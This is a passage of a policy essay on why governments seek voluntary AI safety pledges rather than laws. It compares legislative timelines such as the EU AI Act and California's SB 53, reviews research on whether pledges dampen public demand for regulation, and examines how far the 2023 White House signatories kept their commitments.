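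Some outsiders shared those views. Tech Policy Press's *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argued that policymakers had adopted the vague term "AI safety" partly to placate people with science-fiction fears, and welcomed the term's decline. Defenders of the Seoul approach could reply that severe risks need attention before there is much evidence of harm, because it may be too late to act once that evidence appears.

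France's national interest matched its sincere beliefs. Its leading AI company, Mistral, would gain from light rules and an "open" market, and France had nearly blocked the EU's AI law while trying to weaken its rules for powerful models. Disagreement about risk does not explain why the organisers found no time for the frameworks, since a government that thinks a danger is exaggerated can still spend an hour asking companies whether they did what they promised.

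### What a comparison of hosts can show

The United States, Britain and South Korea asked companies for safety pledges as hosts in 2023 and 2024, while France and India turned to investment and wider use of AI when they hosted in 2025 and 2026. By 2025, the United States had a new president, AI companies were spending far more on data centres, and ministers had already announced several safety pledges. Any of these changes could have affected what a summit produced, even under the same host.

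France and India are not independent cases either. They chaired the Paris summit together, and some policymakers in New Delhi told Nolan that India's summit was a natural continuation of it. Each host had also watched the previous ones, and five hosts would be too few for a statistical test even if none had influenced another.

Comparing governments in mid-2024 is more useful because it holds the period roughly constant. France, Britain and the United States faced the same technology, companies and American president, but France already wanted a different kind of summit. This is reasonable evidence that the host's own views and interests affect what it asks for. It does not show how much of the French position came from conviction and how much from a wish to help French companies.

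A host can pursue other goals and still get safety pledges from companies. South Korea dropped "safety" from the name of its summit and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and the companies still promised there to publish safety frameworks. Macron could have announced €109 billion in investment and also questioned the companies about their frameworks. India could have added a commitment on severe risks to its other two. It is not publicly known whether Indian officials never proposed one, or did and met resistance from the companies or Washington.

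## Why a law takes longer and rewards its authors later

On 21 May 2024, the day 16 companies accepted the safety pledge in Seoul, EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act, a broad law that sets duties according to how risky an AI system is. The Seoul hosts had six months after the Bletchley Park summit to prepare their pledge. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the Act 37 months before its approval, and none of it applied until February 2025.

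### Four attempts to legislate

The table compares the AI Act with three other attempts. "First duty" is the date when someone first had to obey part of the law.

| Law | First proposed | Adopted | First duty | Months to adoption | Months to first duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | February 2025 | 37 | 45 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | July 2020 | December 2024 | January 2026 | 53 | 66 |
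| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 9 | 12 |
| UK frontier AI bill | July 2024 | Not adopted | None | 29 so far | 29 so far |

Even California, which adopted its law the fastest, took more than three times as long as the Biden White House took to obtain its first pledge. But the laws took from nine to 53 months to adopt, so it is too simple to say that laws are slow.

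The figures also depend on the starting date. SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish their safety rules, was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. He had introduced a stricter bill in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom then asked a group of experts what a law should contain, and Wiener used their report to revise SB 53. Counting from the introduction of the vetoed bill, California took 20 months to adopt a law and 23 to impose a duty.

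South Korea also succeeded on its second attempt. Members of its National Assembly introduced several AI bills from July 2020, and a committee combined seven of them in early 2023. The combined bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024, a week after the Seoul summit. The next Assembly merged 19 new bills and passed the result in less than seven months. In both places, the failed bill probably saved time because legislators had already debated many of the issues.

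### What happens after the vote

A law may not be enforceable when it is adopted. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, the Act's first bans applied from February 2025, but its chapter on penalties applied only from August 2025. Duties for makers of general-purpose models, which include frontier models, also began that August. The power to fine those companies began in August 2026, more than five years after the Commission proposed the law.

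Legislators then postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that helps choose between job applicants. Most of these rules were due to take effect in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Without further delays, the Act will be fully in effect 87 months after the Commission proposed it.

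The postponement took only about seven months. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's press notice *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that EU governments gave final approval by the end of that month. Legislators had a deadline, since the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied in August. They also added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. So the EU can legislate on AI within about a year when the subject is narrow, few people will defend the practice and a deadline is close.

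In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) called the changes more cosmetic than real and thought the EU had only given itself more time.

South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. On that timetable the first fine could come no earlier than January 2027, six and a half years after the first bill.

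### Where the months go

Drafting a law takes time because a company that faces a fine will dispute every loose phrase. The law has to define which models it covers and what counts as a breach, and its drafters have to check that the new duties do not contradict existing ones. The Seoul pledge could use the phrase "as appropriate" and leave each signatory to interpret it.

Officials usually also consult companies, campaigners and other departments. The Commission published a discussion paper on AI regulation and asked for comments in February 2020, 14 months before it proposed the Act, so the table makes the EU look somewhat faster than it was.

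A bill then goes through committees and votes. Two committees of the European Parliament shared responsibility for the AI Act, and members proposed more than 3,000 amendments. The member states' governments agreed on their version in December 2022, and Parliament agreed on its own in June 2023. Negotiators did not agree on a single text until December 2023, and lawyers and translators then had to prepare it for the final votes.

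Some of this time was useful. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the Commission's proposal, which dealt mainly with AI built for particular uses. Governments and Parliament were still considering the bill, so they could add a chapter on general-purpose models. If the EU had legislated as fast as Biden's staff collected pledges, the Act would have left out the kind of model that most of the pledges are about.

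After a law is adopted, somebody has to explain exactly what companies must do. In the EU, much of this falls to two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows their published standards can presume that it is obeying the law. In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The European Parliament gives the missing standards as one reason for the postponement. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and it points companies to a code of practice instead.

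Governments also need staff to enforce a law. Each EU country has to set up or choose authorities to enforce the Act, and delays in doing so were another reason for the amendments. Britain hired staff first. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists who test frontier models, but no law gives them a right of access to the models.

Finally, opponents can go to court. Two weeks after Newsom signed a law against deceptive election deepfakes in September 2024, a federal judge blocked most of it on free speech grounds. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A pledge avoids this kind of challenge because a company that dislikes it can decline to sign.

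### Britain's missing bill

In July 2024 Keir Starmer's new Labour government used the King's Speech, in which a British government lists the laws it plans, to promise requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 no British government had published a bill to introduce them. Starmer was no longer prime minister, so he had lost the chance to get political credit for passing the law.

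His successor, Andy Burnham, has not revived the promise. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the chairman of a parliamentary committee that the government was still considering "the full range of potential interventions". Soon afterwards he told an audience at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said this overstated the position, since copyright owners generally enforce their rights by suing.

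A narrower law may arrive first. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it understand AI-related cyber incidents and stop them recurring. The government would still need to consult industry and make further regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the amendment as granting very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Both descriptions could be right, because an amendment can grant wide powers and leave ministers to decide later how to use them.

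The cyber bill also shows how long a British law can take when the government does pursue it. Ministers announced it in the same King's Speech as the frontier AI requirements and introduced it 16 months later. After 27 months, Parliament had still not passed it.

Many MPs want more. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. For example, the government has no legal right to examine models and no power to stop a release. The committee also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

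Ministers object to a law for reasons other than the time it would take. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law. According to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026), Reynolds feared that American and Chinese companies might respond to British regulation by withholding their best models, and he applied the same argument to compulsory testing. Companies do sometimes hold products back. In 2024 Meta kept a version of its Llama model out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, although privacy rules seem to have worried it more than the AI Act.

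Burnham instead wants countries to agree on AI in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the core principle as permanent human control over AI systems. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, listed three others, including independent verification, and objected that "principles are not laws". The G20 leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027, which gives Burnham a fixed date, a public platform and about a year to prepare. Even that may be too long to plan for, since Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought his timeline could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

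### Agreements that need no vote

The political scientist Charles Lipson explained in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) why governments often prefer an exchange of letters or a joint statement to a treaty. An informal agreement needs no ratification, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Governments can reach it quickly, change it easily and avoid a formal, highly visible promise. One of his examples is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which the United States and the Soviet Union settled by messages within days. The bargain included a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey, which a Senate debate would have revealed.

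A president or prime minister can accept a company pledge without asking the legislature. The government and the companies can also revise it at their next meeting, as the White House did when it changed which models the 2023 pledge covered.

The comparison fails on publicity, because governments sometimes choose informality to keep an agreement quiet, while summit hosts want as many people as possible to hear about a pledge. A host gets the speed of an informal agreement and, with a signing ceremony, some of the prestige of a treaty.

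Lipson also recognised that an agreement that is easy to make can be easy to abandon. Governments use treaties to show that they are serious, because breaking one does more damage to their reputation than breaking an informal agreement. Britain faces this choice in 2027. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is gathering evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which countries would probably have to ratify. Burnham has spoken of a "global code", which leaders could announce in Manchester without waiting for any parliament.

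### A simple model of the reward

A little arithmetic shows when speed should matter to an official who wants credit. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose that

expected reward = q × s^t × b

where *q* is the chance that the effort succeeds, *s* is the chance in any month that the official remains in a position to benefit, *t* is the number of months needed and *b* is the size of the reward to that official.

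If *s* is 0.97, an official has about a 69% chance of still being in office after a year and 40% after 30 months. These estimates are too high for some ministers. Michelle Donelan, who collected the companies' safety policies before Bletchley Park, lasted 17 months as technology secretary, and her successor, Peter Kyle, lasted 14. The estimates are too low for a newly elected president with a fixed four-year term, who is very likely to remain in office for the first 30 months and may well leave on a known date after 48.

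The leaders who hosted the early pledges did not stay in power long afterwards. Rishi Sunak lost office six weeks after the Seoul summit. His co-host, President Yoon Suk Yeol, was impeached by South Korea's National Assembly on 14 December 2024, 12 days before the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. Biden left office in January 2025. All three had already received whatever credit the pledges brought, but the Korean law took effect under a different president.

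Suppose a pledge has a 90% chance of success, takes three months and brings a reward of 1. If rewards are discounted by 3% a month, its expected value is 0.9 × 0.97^3 × 1, or about 0.82. A law that brings three times the reward, but has a 30% chance of passing and takes 30 months, is worth 0.3 × 0.97^30 × 3, or about 0.36. The law would have to bring about 6.8 times the pledge's reward to match it.

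The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Choice | Chance of success | Months | Reward | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Slow law, unlikely to pass | 0.3 | 30 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Quick law, unlikely to pass | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Slow law, likely to pass | 0.8 | 30 | 3 | 0.96 |
| Quick law, likely to pass | 0.8 | 10 | 3 | 1.77 |

Two of the laws bring their authors more expected credit than the pledge, and one of those two is slow. With these numbers, raising the law's chance of passing helps its author more than cutting 20 months from the timetable. A law with an 80% chance of passing brings more expected credit than the pledge if it takes no more than about 35 months.

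Delay determines which choice is worth more when the two are otherwise close. If officials never lost their jobs (*s* = 1), the pledge and the unlikely law would both be worth 0.9, so the pledge wins only because the law takes longer.

A pledge's speed therefore makes it the better choice for an official whose position is insecure, if a law would take much longer and its reward, allowing for the chance of failure, is not much larger. A divided legislature strengthens the case for a pledge because a law is less likely to pass and takes months longer. Biden faced a divided legislature after Republicans took control of the House of Representatives in January 2023.

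California was closer to the bottom row. Democrats controlled both chambers, the governor had asked for advice on what to sign, and the bill took nine months. The bill also had one well-known author, which matters because *b* is the reward to a single official. A member of the European Parliament who voted for the AI Act shared the credit with hundreds of colleagues.

Britain fits the model badly. Labour won a large majority in 2024, and a British government with a majority can usually pass the bills it wants. If a frontier AI bill has a 90% chance of success, a delay of 27 months and a reward of 3, it is worth about 1.19, well above the pledge. Yet neither Starmer nor Burnham introduced one. Either ministers think a law would bring them less than twice the credit of a pledge, or something other than delay is stopping them. Two plausible reasons are Reynolds's fear of losing access to the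 best models and a wish to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

The model also leaves out the fact that politicians can get some credit before a law takes effect, as European politicians did when negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act in December 2023. The deal still came 31 months after the proposal, but it was eight months before the Act entered into force. By the time the first bans applied in February 2025, Thierry Breton, the commissioner most closely associated with the Act, had resigned, and Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who had steered it through Parliament, had left his seat.

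Credit for a law can also turn into blame, as when the EU's lawmakers spent part of 2026 answering complaints that their law was too burdensome. Three times the reward may also be too high a figure for a law if the finding by Grimmer and colleagues about frequent credit claims applies here.

### Doing both

Officials don't have to choose between a pledge and a law. An official who obtains the pledge and also pursues the unlikely law can expect 0.82 plus 0.36, which is better than either alone. Officials do pursue both. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that Britain had spent the previous few weeks negotiating with AI companies and the US government to keep its early access to models. His government tabled its cyber security amendment the following week.

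The objection is right unless the pledge and the law compete for scarce time. The same few specialists may have to negotiate with companies and draft clauses, and a legislature can pass only so many bills before its session or term ends. South Korea's first AI bill ran out of time in this way, although nothing suggests that the Seoul pledge was the reason.

It also happens if a pledge makes a law less likely to pass, for example by persuading legislators that the problem is already being handled. In the model, an official whose law is quick and likely to pass should still take the pledge unless it cuts the law's chance of passing from 80% to below about 43%. An official whose law is slow and unlikely to pass has only 0.36 in credit to lose and 0.82 to gain, and should take the pledge even if it ends the bill's chance of passing. These results assume that the official wants only credit, and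 one who wants the law for its own sake might refuse the same pledge.

It also matters whether a pledge comes before or after the law. In September 2024, after the AI Act had become law but before its first duties applied, more than 100 companies signed the EU's AI Pact, a set of voluntary promises to start preparing early. Because the Act had already passed, the pledge could not lose it any votes, and it gave the Commission something to announce before the duties took effect.

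## Whether a pledge reduces public demand for a law

A pledge can weaken a bill even if no legislator mentions the pledge, because worried voters may hear about it and stop asking for a law. The American political scientist Murray Edelman described this kind of reassurance in the 1960s. He was writing mostly about laws that did little for the people they were supposed to protect, but his argument also applies to voluntary promises.

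### How reassurance works

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), Edelman examined why large groups so often accept business regulation that does little for them. He preferred to study quiescence, meaning that people make no demands, rather than apathy, which political scientists usually blamed, because apathy is a state of mind and can't be observed. People may make no demands because they don't care, because they think asking is futile, or because they feel they already have what they wanted.

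Edelman thought people could want resources or symbols from a policy. Resources, for him, included both goods and the freedom to act, while a symbol was a sign that somebody had dealt with a threat. A group that receives only the symbol may demand as little afterward as one that receives resources.

Edelman developed the argument in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), which the economist Arnold Kling quotes at length in a post on Econlib (2010). Edelman argued that small, organised groups have precise information and pursue specific benefits, while large, unorganised groups have vague information, respond to signs that a threat is under control and rarely obtain much. He believed that reassuring laws let the organised groups take more than they otherwise could, and that the most widely publicised parts of a law often mattered least. He wrote that the American broadcasting regulator was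 most emphatic about public service when it let a few owners control more of an area's stations.

Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, gave the example of gas and electricity prices. If unsupervised private companies raised their rates every year or two, customers would protest and demand strict regulation or public ownership, but few protest when a state commission permits the same increases. The table applies his reasoning to an AI pledge.

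| Step | Gas and electricity prices | AI safety pledge |
|---|---|---|
| People fear something they cannot judge | Customers can't tell a fair price from an unfair one | Voters can't tell whether a model is dangerous |
| The government acts in public | A commission supervises the companies | A president or minister announces the companies' promises |
| People feel protected | Customers assume prices would otherwise be higher | Voters assume somebody is checking the models |
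| The organised group gets a tangible benefit | Companies get the increases they want | Companies stay free to build and release models |
| Demand for stronger action fades | Few customers protest | Fewer voters ask for a law |

The fourth step describes the September 2026 accord fairly well, since Trump's promise not to limit AI development let the companies keep a very valuable freedom. The Seoul headline also fits Edelman's point about publicity, because it was about the companies' home continents rather than their unwritten thresholds.

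AI safety also meets the two conditions that Edelman thought made people eager for reassurance: widespread anxiety and facts that are hard to establish. Reassurance works less well when people can see the result for themselves. His example was a poor neighbourhood that wants a traffic light, where everyone knows whether it has been installed.

Edelman thought this could happen even when officials were not cynical. He wrote that they are "naturally eager to be reassured themselves", and that the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them. A minister could therefore sincerely regard a pledge as a step towards a law and still calm the voters whose pressure would have helped to pass that law.

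His argument is a problem for people who want a law instead of a pledge, because most of his examples of empty reassurance are laws. An unenforced law might calm people more than a pledge does, since it looks more serious. South Korea's AI Basic Act could have this effect until the government starts issuing fines.

Kling dismissed Elizabeth Warren's role in a new consumer finance agency as mere reassurance. One reader of the post made a good objection, asking why financial interests were fighting her if her role was only symbolic. Companies' resistance can also help show which AI measures are more than symbolic. Meta signed the White House pledge without changing its policy on model weights, but it held a model back from the EU over regulation there, which it evidently expected to be a greater burden.

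### Placebo policies

Many measures are partly effective. Edelman accepted that an act can be only partly symbolic, and in 2020 the political scientist Allan McConnell named such measures "placebo policies". A government adopts a placebo policy at least partly to show that it has a policy, rather than to deal with the deeper causes of a problem. McConnell's main example is the "Drugs Tsar" whom Britain's Labour government appointed in 1998.

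McConnell argues that governments use placebos to escape a policy trap, where people expect more of them than they can deliver. Bandau's *Self-Inflicted Policy Traps and the Politics of Squaring the Circle* also describes governments under pressure to address a problem that they have only limited capacity to solve. This is a reasonable description of 2023, when voters and experts were worried about AI and nobody had yet worked out how best to test a frontier model. McConnell suggests that a placebo is often the least risky way out of such a trap, and a voluntary pledge carried little risk for the host.

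The words "to some extent" allow for a placebo policy that also does some good, such as Michelle Donelan's request for safety policies before Bletchley Park. Boussaguet and Faucher write in *Symbolic Policy* that all politicians use the symbolic, knowingly or not. If they are right, finding some symbolism in a pledge is very weak evidence about whether it works.

A partly symbolic pledge would do harm if it led people to give up on a law they would otherwise have wanted, much as a sugar pill does most of its harm when the patient skips the real treatment. Several researchers have tested whether voluntary promises have this effect in environmental regulation.

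### Voters, activists and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments to learn how three groups that ask for environmental regulation respond when companies restrain themselves voluntarily. The groups were voters, activists and government officials. The conservation group Audubon helped the researchers reach the activists.

Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Malhotra and colleagues concluded that companies can use modest promises to head off stricter laws. Researchers had studied this source of political power much less than lobbying.

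Researchers use "breadth" for the number of companies taking part in a scheme and "depth" for how much they promise. If breadth reassures people more reliably than depth does, a company can protect itself by joining all its rivals in an undemanding promise. AI summits tend to produce this kind of promise. At Seoul, sixteen companies signed a pledge that let each choose its own thresholds. By the same reasoning, the Paris Declaration of November 2026 should reassure people less, because it does not include Google, Meta or xAI.

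A host who wants political credit also gains from a long list of signatories. The host and the companies can therefore want the same broad, shallow pledge for different reasons, even if neither intends to reduce public demand for a law.

### When the effect shrinks or disappears

Swiss researchers had an unusually good opportunity to study the same question, because the people they surveyed would soon vote on the proposal they were asked about. The Responsible Business Initiative, which campaigners had proposed and which was going to a national vote, would have made Swiss companies legally responsible for harm to people and the environment abroad.

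*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

*What does the public think about corporate responsibility?* (2019) describes a November 2018 survey of more than 3,000 Swiss citizens. Sixty per cent said they would vote for the initiative and 18% said they would vote against it. The researchers predicted that the yes vote would fall to between 50% and 55% if companies took strong voluntary measures. Of those surveyed, 53% thought that companies' existing voluntary measures were not enough.

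A loss of that size leaves most supporters in place but can decide a close vote. The initiative won a majority of voters but failed because it did not win a majority of the Swiss cantons. *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision* (Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer, 2022) records that a weaker counter-proposal, without the liability rule, became law in 2022. Liability for damage had been the most popular policy design in the 2018 survey. We can't tell whether voluntary measures by companies changed the result of the vote.

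Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, sets out a simple model of why such measures might matter:

R = R(P(L), M(L))

The more people think companies are already doing, the less they demand another regulation. The new rule seems less necessary, so they expect it to do less good. The easy improvements also seem to have been made already, so further improvements seem more expensive for companies. An AI pledge can have this effect only if people believe it makes companies do more than they did before.

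If the model is right, critics could restore demand for a law by persuading people that companies are doing less than they claim. Kolcava tested this in late 2019 with 2,112 Swiss citizens. Some read about retailers cutting plastic packaging, and others about car importers offering more electric cars. Part of each group also read a mock magazine article that accused the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating what they do for the environment. A comparison group read only a neutral description of a parliamentary procedure.

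The accusation did change people's beliefs about the companies. Belief that the voluntary measures were effective was 0.68 points lower on a seven-point scale than with the neutral text, at about 3.4 instead of 4.1. People also became more likely to think that protecting the environment was against the companies' interests.

But these people hardly changed their minds about legislation. They were slightly more in favour of making companies report on their progress than those who had read only the companies' promises, but the difference was 0.16 points and only weakly significant. Their support for a law that would drastically cut disposable products or petrol and diesel cars did not change measurably.

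People on the left, and those who cared most about the environment, became less supportive of government intervention after reading about the voluntary measures. People on the right became slightly more supportive, but the change was not statistically significant. Kolcava could not assign people's politics at random, so something else about the two groups may explain the difference. The result is still discouraging for campaigners, because support fell among the people most likely to campaign for a law.

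The American team, Malhotra and colleagues, found that modest promises were enough to reduce demand for a law, whereas the Swiss team, Kolcava and colleagues, found a substantial effect only from credible ones. The Swiss public may have been harder to persuade because a campaign was under way, with organised groups on both sides. People may also have taken a modest promise more seriously when the whole industry had joined.

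The disagreement affects how to judge the White House pledge of 2023, which had many modest promises and no monitoring. The American evidence suggests the pledge could have reduced demand for a law, while the Swiss evidence suggests it should have had little effect. If only credible promises reduce demand, pledges are also less dangerous, because people would mostly give up on a law when companies seemed likely to solve the problem without one. People could still be wrong, since most of them can't check whether a company is keeping its word.

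### What people want from a pledge

People can favor a mix of voluntary company action and government oversight. In *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) asked 1,941 Swiss citizens to choose between pairs of such policies. Each person made five choices, and the researchers randomly varied the policies' features to see which features attracted support.

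People preferred schemes with strong monitoring, openness about results, and a trigger, meaning that the government would pass a law if the voluntary measures failed. The results were similar for two very different subjects, pesticides and investment in fossil fuels. None of the AI pledges has such a trigger.

The Swiss also preferred policies that outside groups had helped to design. NRP 73 (2021), a summary of the research project, reports that people were willing to accept weaker government powers if the process was inclusive. A host that brings researchers and campaigners to a summit may therefore make the public more content with a voluntary pledge, even if those guests have little influence over its text.

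Kolcava and colleagues found that including outsiders also led people to hold parliament less responsible for how the policy turned out. This supports the idea that officials can use joint promises to avoid blame, although the effect was modest and the study was about environmental policy.

### From plastic packaging to AI

None of these experiments covered AI, so they can't show whether demand for an AI law fell after any of the pledges. A single poll couldn't show this either. If 70% of people said they wanted mandatory safety rules for AI companies, the figure might have been 80% without a pledge, or the same. Edelman similarly argued in 1973 that a snapshot of opinion mattered less than how opinion changed after a government acted.

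Pollsters would need to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after a pledge. Even then, a new model or a widely reported accident in the same weeks could have changed people's minds. An experiment would be more reliable, and researchers could easily adapt Kolcava's question. They might ask people to rate, from one to seven, how much they agree that "new legislation should require AI companies to report publicly on how they test for severe risks". Before answering, some people would read that companies had made a pledge, some would read that a president had announced one, and others would read nothing about a pledge.

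Comparing the people who read about the president with those who read only about the companies would test whether a government's approval reassures people. Edelman thought this approval made customers accept higher electricity prices. The plastic and car experiments didn't test it because Kolcava's participants read about companies acting on their own, so the results may underestimate how far a pledge from the White House or a summit would reassure people.

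The effect could also be smaller. Kolcava suggests that people's views are hard to shift when a subject is already under active public debate, and notes that people may dismiss information from a source they disagree with. Many Americans who want strict rules for AI may distrust an accord that Trump announces, however good its terms are. By contrast, some of his supporters might have wanted a law until he told them that the companies would police themselves.

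Fears about AI surrounded the September 2026 accord, so if the 2023 pledges had calmed the public, the effect had worn off by then. This indirect evidence is slight, and it doesn't show that the pledges failed to calm people in 2023, because AI became far more capable over the next three years.

### Who hears about a pledge

People can't be reassured by a promise they have never heard of, and this is the most serious difficulty for the whole idea. Kolcava's survey experiment hid the "next" button for 15 seconds while participants read about the companies' measures, and anyone who got a question about the text wrong had to read it again. Nothing makes people read a news story about an AI summit that carefully, so the effect may disappear outside experiments, as it did for the credit claims that Simas and colleagues studied.

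People who do hear about a pledge may not believe it. More than half of the Swiss already thought voluntary measures were inadequate, and *L* in Kolcava's model barely rises when people think that.

A pledge could still delay a law if it reassured the small minority who follow AI policy closely. Legislators, officials, campaigners and journalists are far more likely than the average voter to know what companies promised at Seoul. Malhotra and colleagues found that modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for strict rules even among activists and government officials.

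Journalists can pass on the reassurance a pledge gives. A legislator who read the Axios headline about Bletchley Park, but not the much weaker statement on testing, could reasonably have concluded that the most urgent part of the problem was being dealt with.

Close attention can also make people harder to reassure. Paul Scharre criticised the White House pledge, and British MPs listed the gaps in their country's arrangements. Unlike most officials who take part in an experiment, they had time to read the texts and reasons to look for faults.

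A pledge's effect on activists may matter most, because they often tell everyone else that a law is needed. Most voters will never compare a pledge with a bill. If activists accept a pledge and turn to another subject, those voters may stop hearing about the bill, and public demand for it could fade even if the pledge did not reassure them.

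## Whether companies kept their promises

The governments that collected AI pledges have published very little about whether companies kept them. Most of the evidence comes from academics, nonprofits, journalists and campaigners, who can usually see only what companies choose to make public. These groups have learned the most about the 2023 White House pledge and the Seoul pledge.

### How the 2023 signatories scored

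In August 2025 Wang and colleagues published the first comprehensive check of the White House pledge. They turned its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own words. One indicator was whether a company lets only the relevant staff reach its model weights. They scored all 16 signatories on documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

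The average score was 53%. (The conference version by Wang and colleagues has 54% in its abstract but 53.3% in its results.) OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, all above 70%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. No company met all 30 indicators.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
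| Labelling AI content | 92% | Companies that make no sound or images passed automatically |
| Public reports | 64% | All 16 described their models' abilities; five published safety evaluations |
| Research on social risks | 55% | Two showed that their trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority |
| Information sharing | 53% | Two had agreements to share non-public information with the US government |
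| Red-teaming | 35% | Two tested for every danger that the pledge listed |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | None got credit for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reports of flaws | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten scored zero |

Companies scored far higher on labelling than on their other promises, although the DeepLearning.AI article had called it the only demanding one in 2023. Even the eight companies whose models make sound or images averaged 84%. Many of them follow an industry standard for recording where a picture came from, and six of the eight help run the body that sets it. The shared standard may have made this promise easier to keep than observers expected.

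Companies also did well on promises that helped them sell their products. Every signatory described what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but fewer than a third published the results of safety tests.

The two averages for protecting model weights differ because the paper scores Palantir inconsistently. Palantir gets zero in the paper's text, which produces the 17% in the abstract, but full marks in the detailed scores, which raises the average to 23%. In both versions, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators and Meta met none.

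A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Seven of the eight commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything, and a company that protects its model weights very well might not describe how, because a description could help a thief. The low scores for outsiders' reports of flaws are harder to excuse, because a prize for finding weaknesses works only if outsiders know that it exists.

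The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge fit the first group's businesses better. The scores support this, as a company's business seems to matter more than when it signed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all July signatories, had the six highest scores. Inflection, the only other July signatory, scored 37%, below the September average.

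The study cannot show that the pledge changed companies' behaviour. It has no scores from before July 2023 or for companies that never signed, so a company could have earned most of its points for things it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories of future pledges report after six months on what they had done, partly to show what they had changed.

Vague wording also made the scoring difficult. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and at first agreed on only 76% of the scores. They gave companies the benefit of the doubt in hard cases. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

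The companies sometimes judged themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave no credit for that because the promise was about sharing more than what the public can read. More usefully, Anthropic published a page listing each of its commitments beside the steps it had taken, so readers could at least see what the company was claiming.

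### Britain's early access to models

It is hard to say that any company broke its word after the Bletchley Park summit, because the chair's statement contained no promise of access. According to press reports, Sunak went further in his summit speech, saying that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave the British government, but nobody published the details.

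In April 2024, nearly six months after the summit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then its most powerful model, without leaving time for the institute to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

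The AI Safety Institute (AISI) gave a more positive account. Writing about tests it had run that April, it reported "real engagement" from leading companies and said it had examined a frontier model before release. Examining one model is consistent with Politico's finding. AISI carried out several pre-release tests before it changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

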